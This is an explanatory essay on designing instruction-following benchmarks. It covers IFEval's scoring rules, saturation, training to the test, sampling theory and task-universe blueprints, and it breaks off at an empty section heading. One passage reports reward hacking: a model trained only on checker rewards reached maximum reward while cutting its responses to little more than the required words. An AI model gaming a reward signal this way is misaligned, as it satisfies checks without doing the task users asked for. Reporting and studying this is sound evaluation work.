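# Building evaluations of instruction following that stay novel and representative

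## What instruction-following tests measure and why their scores lose meaning

An instruction-following test measures whether a language model does what a request tells it to do. Developers publish test scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare training methods. The tests focus on requirements that are easy to state and easy to get wrong, such as a word limit, a required format or a word to leave out. Readers take a high score to mean that the model will follow ordinary users' instructions. Whether they are right depends on the test's contents and the model's training.

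### A request, its task and its constraints

A user might ask a model, "Write a note telling my tenants that the water will be off on Thursday. Use at most 100 words and keep the tone friendly." *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes requests like this as a task plus one or more constraints. The task here is to write the note about the water. A constraint is a requirement that the response must meet, and this request has two, the word limit and the friendly tone. "At most 100 words" and "at most 50 words" belong to the same constraint type (also called a template), a family of constraints that differ only in their values.

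A short program called a checker can decide whether a response meets the word limit. It splits the response at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the count with 100, so a note of 104 words fails and one of 100 passes. The checker takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. However, it ignores whether the response does the task, so a 90-word poem about cats would also pass. Someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as a word. "Shut-off" is one word if the program splits only at spaces, but two if it also splits at hyphens.

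No short program can recognise a friendly tone, so test builders check constraints like this with a judge, a language model that reads the request, the response and a written criterion and answers yes or no. Judges allow tests of tone, content and quality, but they make mistakes. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer et al., 2026) compared its judge with human annotators and measured an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested general-purpose models as judges and found them weak at detecting errors, the most important part of a judge's job when most responses are good.

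A prompt, its constraints and the rule for scoring the response together make up an item, one scored case in the test.

### IFEval and its four scores

The historical starting point is IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval), which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Human ratings were slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and ratings by a model were only as reliable as that model, so they included only constraints that a program could check. The 25 constraint types include limits on words, sentences and paragraphs, required and forbidden keywords, output in JSON (a standard data format), text entirely in lowercase, a fixed closing phrase and a ban on commas. They chose types that they thought were "either easy to verify or common in real-world applications", so a type could qualify by being easy to verify, even if users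 rarely ask for it.

Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base request, such as "write an essay." They used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. They used it again to rephrase the prompts, because if every word limit came in the same sentence, nobody could tell whether a tested model handles word limits or only that sentence. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

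The result was 541 prompts. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that 305 carry one constraint, 179 carry two and 57 carry three, which makes 834 constraints, or about 1.5 per prompt. Some of the constraints are very easy to meet. One published sample is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of "less than 487 words". The response printed beside it gives a name, a place and a year in about a dozen words, and nearly any sensible answer would also pass.

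IFEval reports four accuracies, one for each combination of two passing rules and two ways of counting. Under the strict rule, the checker runs on the response as it stands. Under the loose rule, it also runs on edited versions of the response. The edits remove the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these. Including the original, that makes eight versions, and a constraint passes if any version meets it. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that pass, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which every constraint passes.

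Five invented responses, with ten constraints between them, are enough to work out all four.

| Constraints in the prompt | What the response did | Passed, strict | Passed, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words; a title in double angle brackets | 44 words, with the title | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All lowercase; include "harbour" | Opened with the line "Here is your caption:", then met both | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
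| Three bullet points; include "deposit"; end with "P.S. Bring the keys" | Met the first two, but set "keys" in bold | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| At least 100 words; no commas | 80 words, no commas | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| At most 60 words | 70 words, 15 of them in the last line | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Under the strict rule, 6 of 10 constraints pass, so instruction-level accuracy is 60%. Only the first prompt meets all its constraints, so prompt-level accuracy is 20%. Under the loose rule, instruction-level accuracy is 90% (9 of 10) and prompt-level accuracy is 80% (4 of 5).

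The loose rule allows the opening line in the second response and the bold type in the third, which seems fair. It also passes the fifth response, which has 70 words when the user asked for 60. Zhou and colleagues warned of such false passes and offered the loose figure as a complement to the strict one. If the third response's bullet points are asterisks, deleting the asterisks fixes the ending but destroys the list. No single version of the text then meets all three constraints, yet the response gets full marks because the loose rule uses the most favourable version for each constraint separately.

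These invented responses exaggerate the spread. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at instruction level under the strict rule, and 79.3% and 85.4% under the loose one. Still, an "IFEval score" reported without its rule and level is uncertain by more than eight points. Prompt-level scores are lower because a response counts only if it meets every constraint. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, with independent failures, meets three at once only 73% of the time. *WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in requests from real users. As the number of constraints rose, fewer responses met all of them, while the share of individual constraints that models met hardly changed.

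Strong models have since come close to the maximum score on IFEval. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) ran 321 of IFEval's English prompts and reported loose prompt-level scores of 95.0% for GPT-5, 95.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 96.3% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. These differences are too small to rank the models. A test is called saturated when it can no longer tell the best models apart.

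### How training comes to share the test's constraints

Part of the rise surely reflects better models, but developers also train on IFEval's constraint types in two main ways.

One is supervised training on synthetic data, in which a model learns to imitate example responses written by another model. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of openly documented models, describes the method. Its developers wrote one or two sample instructions for each of IFEval's 25 constraint types. They then gave GPT-4o a sample and a short description of a person, and had it write a new instruction that such a person might give, along with a response. This produced 29,980 instruction-response pairs. When the developers retrained their 8-billion-parameter model without any of the data generated from such personas, which also included mathematics and coding problems, its IFEval score was 53.6 instead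 of 72.8. The instruction pairs may therefore not account for the whole difference. Yet the mathematics and coding scores changed by less than two points on most tests, and the score on AlpacaEval 2, a judged test of general chat, was about a point higher without the data.

The other way is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* introduced as a training stage. The model writes several responses to one prompt, a checker scores each response, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. If the prompts use IFEval's constraint types, the program that assigns the reward checks the same things as the program that later scores the test. Such prompts are easy to obtain. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses a public training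 set of 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints from IFEval and a companion list of training types.

Training can raise a test's score even when the reward doesn't come from the test's checkers. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained on constraints in IFEval's style but took the reward from a judge working through a checklist. IFEval scores rose by up to 11.1 points.

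A filter for leaked test items does not catch training on a test's constraint types. *Tulu 3* compared its training prompts with the test prompts and removed material that shared too many runs of eight words or word fragments. A prompt with a new topic and new wording passes such a filter even when its constraint type comes from the test. Contamination means that a model has seen test items, or close variants of them, before or during the test. Training to the test means training on the kinds of task a test contains, whether or not the model sees the items themselves.

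Training on the types of constraint a test uses is a legitimate way to improve a model, since a user who sets a word limit benefits from a model that has learned to keep to one. But it makes the test score a less reliable guide to how well the model follows other instructions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that IFEval's constraint types make up a tenth of the constraints in users' requests, and that a model meets 70% of these and 70% of all the others. Its test score then matches its success rate across all constraints. After the developer trains it on the tested types, the model meets 95% of them and 71% of the rest. Its test score has risen by 25 points, but its success rate across all constraints has risen only from 70% to 73.4% (a tenth of 95 plus nine tenths of 71). The test scored every item correctly both times, but the tested types no longer represent the untested ones.

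A second distortion arises because checkers don't assess whether a response does the task. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards from checkers alone. Its IFEval score rose by 5.2 points and its reward reached the maximum, but the median length of its responses on a separate set of prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Some responses contained little more than the required words. On two other tests, in which judges also look at content, the model lost 1.8 and 0.8 points. Those losses are small enough to be noise, but the drop in length is much harder to attribute to noise.

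A score can rise even when nobody trained the model to do well on the test. Wei and colleagues trained a base model only on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers, and its average success on IFEval rose by 6.5 points.

### Novelty and representativeness

A score can therefore mislead because the test is no longer new to the model, or because the test never resembled what users ask. A test is novel to a particular model if the model's training did not include the test's items, close variants of them, or its constraint types. Tests lose novelty over time, and the same test can be new to one model but not to another. A test is representative if its items match, in kind and proportion, the requests that the score is supposed to stand for. Training a model does not change how representative a test is, but a change in what users ask for can.

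A test can be novel or representative without being both. IFBench, which Pyatkin and colleagues released as a successor to IFEval, has 58 constraint types that IFEval lacks. One requires the length of every word to be a prime number, and another requires each line to be indented further than the last. Pyatkin and colleagues took their base requests from real users and some of their ideas for constraints from people who use language models, but they concede that the constraints "might sometimes seem unnatural or contrived". A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model's skill does not extend to unfamiliar constraints, but weaker evidence about how well the model handles everyday requests, such as writing a note to tenants.

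WildIFEval, by Lior and colleagues, consists of 7,523 real requests that people typed into Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. The most common constraints are to include, avoid or emphasise some content, whereas IFEval's mostly concern form. Requests have 3.25 constraints on average, which is probably higher than in everyday use, because Lior and colleagues kept only the tenth of requests that a model most confidently classed as constrained writing tasks, and a second model decided how finely to split them into constraints. They also excluded coding requests and requests in languages other than English.

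The logs behind WildIFEval were also public before the test existed, and *SEQUOR* (2026), a later test of constraint following, draws on the same logs. Developers often train on real conversations. *Tulu 3*, for example, used 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a similar public collection. This doesn't show that a given model has trained on WildIFEval's items, but a builder who wants a fresh test cannot assume that it hasn't, and that assumption becomes less safe with each new generation of models.

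It is hard to make a test both novel and representative. Authentic requests mostly come from logs that others can read, while constraints invented to be unfamiliar tend not to reflect what people want. Fixing one problem doesn't fix the other, because new items can still cover the wrong requests and a test with better coverage can still be exposed.

### The order of work

Representativeness comes first because a builder can't renew a test sensibly without knowing what the new items should resemble. The builder treats the test as a sample from a task universe, the full set of requests that the score should stand for, then describes that universe in writing and asks experts whether the planned content covers it. These steps should come before deciding how many items to draw, writing or generating them, and choosing which constraints go to checkers and which to judges. The numbers in the worked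 examples are for an invented test of 500 prompts for a general chat assistant.

Once the items exist, the builder turns to novelty, checking for signs that models have already seen the items and planning how to keep the test fresh after release. When a score rises, the builder has to separate a real gain in instruction following from the effect of training to the test. Controlled training experiments give some idea of how far skill on one set of constraint types carries over to another. Finally, the builder decides which claims about a model the score can support.

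## Treating a test as a sample from a universe of tasks

A developer who tests a model on 500 requests wants to know how it would handle the millions of requests outside the test. Educational testers have long faced the same problem. A spelling test of 50 words, for example, is useful only as a guide to how well a pupil would spell other words. One answer, domain-sampling theory, treats the items in a test as a sample from a much larger set of possible items, so the test score estimates the score on the whole set.

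### Domain sampling and the universe score

The items on a test can be treated as a sample, just as the people who take it usually are. Lord (1955), in *Sampling Fluctuations Resulting from the Sampling of Test Items*, studied the error that comes from choosing one set of items rather than another. He showed that the Kuder-Richardson coefficients, which testers already used to report a test's consistency, measure this error. In 1957 the psychologist Robert Tryon rebuilt the theory of reliability on the same idea. Earlier theorists had assumed that the parts of a test were equivalent, but Tryon argued that the familiar formulas also hold if the items are a representative sample from what he called a behaviour domain. Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* (1967) then taught the "domain-sampling model" to a generation of students.

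Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser widened the idea in 1963 to cover more than the choice of items. Another examiner might have marked the test, or the pupil might have taken it on another day. They therefore described a universe of observations, any of which would have served the tester's purpose equally well. Cronbach's group later defined a person's universe score as the "mean score over all acceptable observations", as quoted in Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory* (1981).

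A language model's universe score is the average score it would get over the whole task universe, which nobody can observe directly. If a model's universe score is 78% and it gets 82% on one random set of items, the sampling error is four points, and it might have scored 75% on another random set. Cronbach's group avoided the older term "true score" because a score can stand for more than one universe. A model has one universe score for requests in English and another for requests in all languages, and a tester has to decide which one the test should estimate.

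### Why longer tests rank models more reliably

In domain-sampling theory, reliability is the correlation between two tests of the same length, each a random sample from the same domain. To derive a formula for it, we assume that a group of models takes both tests, that each test has k items scaled to have a variance of 1, and that the correlation between two items across the models averages r.

The variance of a model's total on one test is the sum of k item variances, each equal to 1, and k(k−1) covariances between different items, each equal to r on average. That makes k + k(k−1)r, or k(1+(k−1)r). The covariance between the two totals is simpler. Each of the k items on the first test pairs with each of the k items on the second, which gives k²r. Both totals have the same variance, so the correlation is the covariance divided by that variance:

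reliability = k²r / k(1+(k−1)r) = kr / (1+(k−1)r)

Psychologists know this as the Spearman-Brown formula. If r is 0.1, a single item has a reliability of 0.1. With 25 items the reliability is 2.5/3.4, or 0.74, and with 100 items it is 10/10.9, or 0.92. Many weak items make a good test together because what they have in common accumulates faster than their individual quirks. The reliability is also the squared correlation between the test score and the universe score, so scores on the 25-item test would correlate at about 0.86 with the universe scores.

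The value of r depends on the models as well as the items. In a group that includes weak and strong models, the strong ones tend to pass more items of every sort, so the items correlate. In a group of models with nearly equal skill, most of the remaining differences are quirks, so the items correlate less. If r falls to 0.01, the reliability of a 100-item test drops from 0.92 to 0.50, although no item has changed. This happens on a saturated test, so a reliability figure from 2023 may not hold for the models of 2026.

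### Ranking models and estimating their level

A correlation doesn't change if every score goes up by ten points. Suppose two models have universe scores of 80% and 70%, but a test happens to contain easy items, so they score 90% and 80%. The order of the models and the gap between them are correct, but both scores are ten points too high. The reliability formula covers errors in comparing models. A claim that a model meets 80% of users' requests can also be wrong because the test happened to include easy or hard items.

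To separate the two errors, a tester can split a model's score on an item into four parts: the overall average, the model's general strength or weakness, the item's ease or difficulty, and a remainder. The remainder includes chance and any trouble the model has with that particular item. Each part except the average has a variance, called a variance component.

In an invented set of pass-or-fail items on which models average 80%, the variance is 0.01 for models, 0.06 for items and 0.09 for the remainder. The correlation r is again 0.1, since it equals 0.01/(0.01+0.09), the model variance divided by itself plus the remainder. On a 100-item test, the error variance for comparing models is 0.09/100, which gives a standard error of 3 points for each score. The error variance for estimating a model's level is (0.06+0.09)/100, which gives a standard error of about 3.9 points.

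Each purpose has its own reliability-like coefficient. In the invented example, it is 0.92 for comparisons and 0.87 for levels. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory Slides* (2025), from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), includes an example where the two are 0.74 and 0.68. The coefficient for levels can never be higher than the one for comparisons, because it includes all the same sources of error plus the difficulty of the items.

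### Facets and generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser founded, applies this splitting to every aspect of a test that could have been different. A facet is a dimension along which items or testing conditions vary. In an instruction-following test, the facets include constraint type, topic, wording, the number of turns in the conversation and, if judges do the scoring, the choice of judge. The tester first runs a generalizability study to estimate how much variance each facet contributes. The tester then uses these estimates in a decision study to predict how accurate other test designs would be.

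In a study of disaster survivors described by Shavelson and Webb, two interviewers questioned each of 20 survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Real differences between survivors had a variance of 1.84, but the interaction between survivor and interviewer had almost as much, 1.82, so how anxious a survivor seemed depended heavily on who asked the questions. Disagreement between raters about particular survivors contributed only 0.27. With two interviewers and two raters, the coefficient for comparing survivors was 0.56. The same estimates imply about 0.62 for four interviewers and one rater, and about 0.45 for one interviewer and four raters. All three designs produce four ratings of each survivor, so the improvement comes entirely from using more interviewers instead of more raters.

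*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied the method to language models. In one application, three judges scored 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average score, and their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judging prompt contributed less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that has an answer key and so needs no judge, differences between items within the same category accounted for 72.2%. Adding items would therefore reduce error much more on MMLU than on a test like AILuminate. For AILuminate, Messing projected that using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would nearly halve the standard error.

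Before estimating any of this, the tester must decide which facets are random and which are fixed. A facet is random if the conditions in the test stand for a larger set, and fixed if the tester wants to draw conclusions about those conditions alone. Messing treated items and prompt wordings as random but judge models as fixed, because evaluators choose their judges deliberately and seldom want to generalize to all possible judges.

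For instruction following, the most important decision is whether to treat constraint types as fixed or random. IFEval has 541 prompts but only 25 constraint types. If the types are fixed, the score describes performance on those 25 types, and adding prompts can make it as precise as needed. If they are random, the 25 types are a sample from a larger set, and writing more prompts of the same types doesn't enlarge that sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's success rate varies between types with a standard deviation of 15 points. Even if the 25 types were drawn at random, the choice of types would add a standard error of 15/√25, or 3 points, to the estimate for constraints in general, and more prompts of the same types wouldn't reduce it.

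### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied similar reasoning to AI benchmarks in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026). The report distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often treat as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

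Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and an evaluator can reduce that uncertainty by running each question many times. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because it depends on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark, and repeat runs can't remove that uncertainty.

That is why two models can differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second. Suppose two models take the invented 500-prompt test of a chat assistant, and each prompt has the same outcome on every run. Model A passes 400 prompts and model B passes 385. Both pass 330 of them, A alone passes 70, B alone passes 55, and both fail the remaining 45. On these 500 prompts, A is better by exactly three points, with no uncertainty. But A's lead comes from the 125 prompts where the models disagree, which split 70 to 55, and another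 draw of prompts might have split the other way. The standard error of the difference over prompts like these is about 2.2 points, so a 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 points. Because that interval includes zero, the test doesn't settle which model is better on similar requests.

Keller and colleagues estimated benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy for 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary published alongside the study, the usual standard error of a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who uses it for the fixed benchmark may miss real differences.

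They also tried generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, such a model sets the log-odds of passing an item equal to the AI system's ability minus the item's difficulty. It treats difficulties as random draws from a distribution whose spread is estimated from the data. Generalized accuracy is the average probability of passing over that whole distribution, not just over the questions in the benchmark. When the model's assumptions hold, its accuracy estimates are similar to those from simple averages but have narrower intervals. However, the model requires more assumptions, and only some of them can be checked against the data.

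A mixed model can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about small tables and judging logical arguments. Results on the table problems varied more between questions than results on the argument task, but were more consistent on any single question. An instruction-following score of 83% could likewise come from a model that always fails one type of constraint or from one that occasionally fails each type, and asking again would help only with the second.

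Generalized accuracy covers only questions *similar to those in the benchmark*, so results from a benchmark of comma bans and keyword counts generalize only to more comma bans and keyword counts. Most readers want a universe score for a wider range of tasks, and statistical methods can't supply one from a benchmark that leaves those kinds of task out.

### Loevinger's objection: there is no population of items

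In 1965 the psychologist Jane Loevinger attacked the foundation of the whole approach in *Person and Population as Psychometric Concepts*. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. The formulas for sampling error describe random samples, and a random sample has to come from a population.
2. A population, even an infinite one, needs some principle by which one could in theory list its members.
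3. No such principle exists for test items. An item comes into being when somebody writes it, and nobody can list all the items that people might have written.
4. Test builders therefore invent and select items. They don't draw them at random.
5. So the formulas don't apply, and the phrase "universe score" refers to nothing.

Premise 4 is true of most instruction-following tests. Zhou and colleagues chose IFEval's constraint types partly because a program could check them, and Pyatkin and colleagues looked for constraints that models had not met. Neither group chose constraints at random. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, defends the idea of a domain but concedes this point. He suspects that test writers commonly produce their best items first, and that later items fit the domain less clearly and start to form separate groups. A tester who uses the reliability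 formula to predict the effect of adding items is conjecturing that the unwritten items will behave like the written ones.

Premise 3 is weaker for language models than it was for the psychological tests of 1965. A company that runs a chat assistant has a log of its users' requests. It can number last month's requests and draw 500 at random, which gives it a population, a list and a real random sample. The objection applies again if the builder throws out awkward requests after the draw, or claims that the result also holds for next year's users. A program that generates items also supplies a population, though one that is only as interesting as the template behind it. For example, the template "at most N words", with N from 20 to 500, has 481 members.

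### Replies that do without a random draw

Most builders don have a complete log and have no reason to care about only one template, so they need a reply that works when people write the items. One is to reject premise 2. To define a population, a builder may need only a rule for telling whether a given request belongs to it, not a way to list its members. For example, "Any English request for a piece of writing that includes at least one limit on length" is a usable rule, although nobody could list every request that satisfies it.

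Michael Kane's *A Sampling Model for Validity* (1982) builds on such universes by defining an attribute as a person's average over a universe of observations. Validity is then how accurately a test score estimates that average, and reliability is how closely such estimates agree. On this account, the claim that a test's items represent the universe needs evidence. One way to get it is to have a second team write new items to the same description. Similar model scores on the two sets support the claim, while widely different scores mean that the first set was probably not representative or the description was too vague.

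Kane's model also explains how a test can become more reliable and less valid at once. Standardizing a test fixes some of its facets, which removes a source of disagreement between versions but introduces a systematic error if the universe of interest includes conditions the tester left out. A test made up entirely of word limits might produce nearly the same ranking every time and still be a poor estimate of how well models follow instructions in general.

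McDonald suggests a practical way to check whether a domain exists, which is to ask whether the builder, given the items so far, can see how to write one more "of the same kind". In his example, a test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies runs out of questions after nine, but Haydn's 104 symphonies might be enough to treat as infinite. McDonald considers being able to write one more item a weak but important requirement. Being able to continue indefinitely is desirable, but much harder to guarantee. If no larger domain exists, he argues, adding or removing a single item changes what the test measures, and two forms of a test could never measure the same thing.

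IFEval easily meets the weak requirement, since anyone who has seen its ban on commas can write a ban on semicolons. It is harder to say whether an instruction to use a friendly tone, or IFBench's rule that every word must have a prime number of letters, is also "of the same kind". People who disagree about that have different domains in mind, and a larger sample won't settle their disagreement. McDonald advises describing the attribute precisely enough that an item writer knows what to write, and accepting that some attributes have no large domain.

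The statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey gave a concise reply in 1956, before Loevinger wrote. They compared an inference to a bridge with two spans. Statistics supports the first span, which leads from the observations to a population of "things like these". The second leads from there to the population the researcher cares about, and it rests only on knowledge of the subject. For a test, the first span ends at the items that the same people would have produced by the same procedure on another occasion. Generalized accuracy in the NIST report is accuracy on those items.

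This keeps the standard error usable by limiting what it covers. A builder can use it to estimate how far a score might move with another batch of similar items, provided that the first batch behaves roughly like a random one. The standard error can't show that items like these resemble users' requests. Builders argue for that separately, by describing the universe of tasks and having experts compare the items with it. Loevinger's objection is therefore most serious when people rely on a narrow confidence interval instead of making that argument.

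### The view that an ability causes the scores

The Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom instead considers a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes its liquid expand, so its readings don't need to be a representative sample of a universe of readings. Similarly, if a single ability to follow instructions caused success on every kind of constraint, a test of odd and unrepresentative constraints could still measure it.

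Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter in a textbook on AI measurement, adopts Borsboom's definition of validity and gives an example of how a test can fail it. Suppose the items in a coding benchmark come from a popular tutorial website, and the best-scoring models trained on that site. The ranking is stable and passes every check of internal consistency, but memorized solutions, not coding skill, cause the high scores. More items from the same site would make the estimate more precise without making it more valid.

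*Test Scores as Samples*, a chapter in the book *Frontiers of Test Validity Theory*, argues that even domain sampling depends on causes, although minimal ones, because without them we would have no reason to expect a generalization from test to domain to remain stable. This is persuasive for models that change. A random sample of last month's requests supports a claim about all of last month's requests by arithmetic alone, whatever produced the model's answers. But expecting the same success rate after an update, or with a new group of users, requires assuming that whatever made the model succeed is still at work.

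The causal view is demanding, however. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) doubts that researchers can yet show that abilities such as reasoning exist inside language models as distinct causes. Studies of models' internal workings have mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviour, such as handling a particular place name or doing addition. Freiesleben prefers an older account, by Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in which a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations with other constructs and with observable results. For instruction following, a researcher would predict which other skills should rise and fall with it, and then check.

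The Stanford chapter acknowledges that test scores alone can't reveal their causes, since different causal structures can produce identical data. But AI researchers can retrain the test-taker and see which scores change, which psychologists can rarely do. A shared ability becomes more plausible if training on one set of constraints also improves success on very different ones. If only the trained types improve, the model has more likely learned separate habits.

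### What each view allows a tester to claim

Suppose a model's prompt-level score on the invented 500-prompt test is 80%. The claim "the model follows instructions" could then mean four different things, and each needs its own support.

| Reading of the score | What the tester may claim | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The fixed test | The model passes about 80% of these 500 prompts | Correct scoring, and enough runs to average out the model's inconsistency |
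| Items like these | It would pass about 80% of other prompts made in the same way, within a margin of error | Items that behave roughly like a random draw from that procedure |
| A described task universe | It would pass about 80% of the requests in that universe | The conditions above, plus evidence that the items represent the universe |
| An ability that causes the scores | It has a general ability to follow instructions, which should also help with unfamiliar constraints | Evidence that such an ability exists and produces the scores, for example from retraining |

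The third reading is enough for a company that wants to know how often its assistant will satisfy its current users. It doesn't matter to those users whether the model has one general ability or a thousand separate habits, as long as the habits cover what they ask for. If one model of each kind had a universe score of 80%, the two would be equally good at following instructions on this reading. The model with the general ability would have an advantage only when a user asked for something outside the universe, and nobody could have predicted that advantage from the score.

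## Writing down the task universe

Testers need a description of the task universe before they can claim that a score holds for it. Many benchmarks lack one. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that the builders of these benchmarks still draw questions from some distribution of tasks but leave it implicit, so readers can't tell which requests the average score represents.

The builder describes the task universe in six steps. They state the claim that the score must support, name the users and the setting, list the facets, set the boundaries, and assign weights. Finally, they write the blueprint, a table of the share of the test that each part of the universe receives.

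### The claim, the users and the setting

An item writer needs a more specific claim than "Our assistant is good at following instructions." For the invented 500-prompt test, a usable claim would be: "In an average month, the assistant meets every stated constraint in X% of the English writing requests that adults send through our app." "Every stated constraint" means that a prompt passes only if the response meets all of its constraints, and that expectations the user never mentioned don't count. "An average month" rules out a sample taken only in exam season. "Through our app" excludes requests sent through products that other companies build on the same model.

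The builder then describes in more detail who the users are, what they are trying to do, whether they attach documents, and what is in the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a company gives the model before the user's first message. If the company also wants to use the model for customer service, it should write a second claim and a second universe.

### The facets of a request

The water notice to tenants, with its 100-word limit and friendly tone, has a value on each of the main facets.

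| Facet | Possible values | The note to tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write new text, edit the user's text, explain, advise | Write new text |
| Constraint type | Format, content, length, style | Length and style |
| Number of constraints | One, two, three or more | Two |
| Scope | The whole response, one part of it, later responses too | The whole response |
| Source of the instruction | The user, the system prompt | The user |
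| Turn | Opening message, later message | Opening message |
| Language | English, Hindi, and so on | English |
| Conflict with another instruction | Yes, no | No |

Builders have to judge how finely to divide constraint types. Lior and colleagues sorted the constraints in WildIFEval into eight types: inclusion or avoidance, editing, quality, length, format and structure, focus or emphasis, persona and role, and style and tone. The invented test uses four broader groups. Broad groups need fewer items but can hide differences in difficulty. Length was the hardest type for the models that Lior and colleagues tested, and many failures involved exact counts, such as a script of 300 words. A builder might therefore separate exact lengths from upper limits.

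Tests often vary the number of constraints per task too little. According to *ComplexIF* (2026), most benchmark tasks have one or two, whereas real requests often combine several, including constraints on both format and meaning. Once a test is popular, other researchers may copy its proportions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) built new items with the same mix of one, two and three constraints as IFEval. That mix comes from how Zhou and colleagues built IFEval in 2023 and does not reflect how people write requests.

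Constraints can also depend on each other. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) used ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions combine constraints in four ways: all at once, as a chain of steps, as a choice between branches, or nested inside one another. If a response fails a constraint that others depend on, it fails those too. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, gives the example of a rule that customers get automatic refunds below a certain balance unless their fraud score is too high. A model that handles each condition correctly on its own may still get the combination wrong.

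The source of an instruction matters most when instructions conflict. If the system prompt limits answers to 100 words and the user asks for 500, no response can satisfy both. The builder has to either decide whose instruction takes priority before anyone can score the item, or exclude such conflicts and report the exclusion.

Most tests consist of opening messages, but much of a conversation comes later. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to classify user messages in WildChat. It labelled 27% as initial requests, 40% as new requests later in a conversation, and 27% as repeats of an earlier request with added feedback, such as a correction. After the fifth turn, 83% were repeats with feedback. These follow-ups averaged 272 characters, compared with 725 for initial requests. A message like "shorter, please" makes sense only alongside the earlier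 messages.

Some facets don't combine freely. Jayakumar and colleagues put three of IFEval's constraint types, all about capital or lowercase letters, in a separate category called "English". Hindi script has no capitals, so a test that covers English and Hindi can't give every constraint type the same share in each language.

### Guttman's mapping sentence

The social scientist Louis Guttman devised the mapping sentence, a compact way to write down a task universe. It uses ordinary words to connect the people under study, the facets of the tasks they receive and the range of possible results. Guttman used the approach to define the universe of intelligence items. An item belongs if it sets a mental task governed by an objective rule and that rule orders the answers from more to less correct.

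For the invented chat assistant, a mapping sentence could read:

> An adult user of the app asks the assistant in English to (write / edit / explain / advise) in (an opening / a later) message, under (one / two / three or more) constraints, mainly on (format / content / length / style), which apply to (the whole response / part of it / later responses too), come from (the user / the system prompt) and (do / do not) conflict with another instruction; the response meets (all / some / none) of the constraints.

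The final bracket is the range of results, and the others are facets. "Adult" and "English" have no alternatives, so they are fixed. The score therefore won't cover children or other languages. Multiplying the options in the other brackets gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 1,152 kinds of request. A test of 500 prompts can't include them all, so the builder must decide which facets to control closely.

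A mapping sentence can also expose gaps. Researchers in Guttman's tradition had divided intelligence items into verbal, numerical and spatial ones. They then classified these three kinds by two simpler questions, whether the material was symbolic or concrete and whether it concerned people or the physical world. These filled three of the four possible combinations, leaving out concrete material about people. That gap suggested a new kind of item on dealing with others.

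The same method works for constraints, each of which requires or forbids something about either form or content. A test with required bullet points, banned commas and required topics is missing forbidden content, such as "don't mention the rent". The method can't supply a facet that nobody has thought of, so the builder should still read a few hundred real requests before settling the sentence.

### Setting the boundaries

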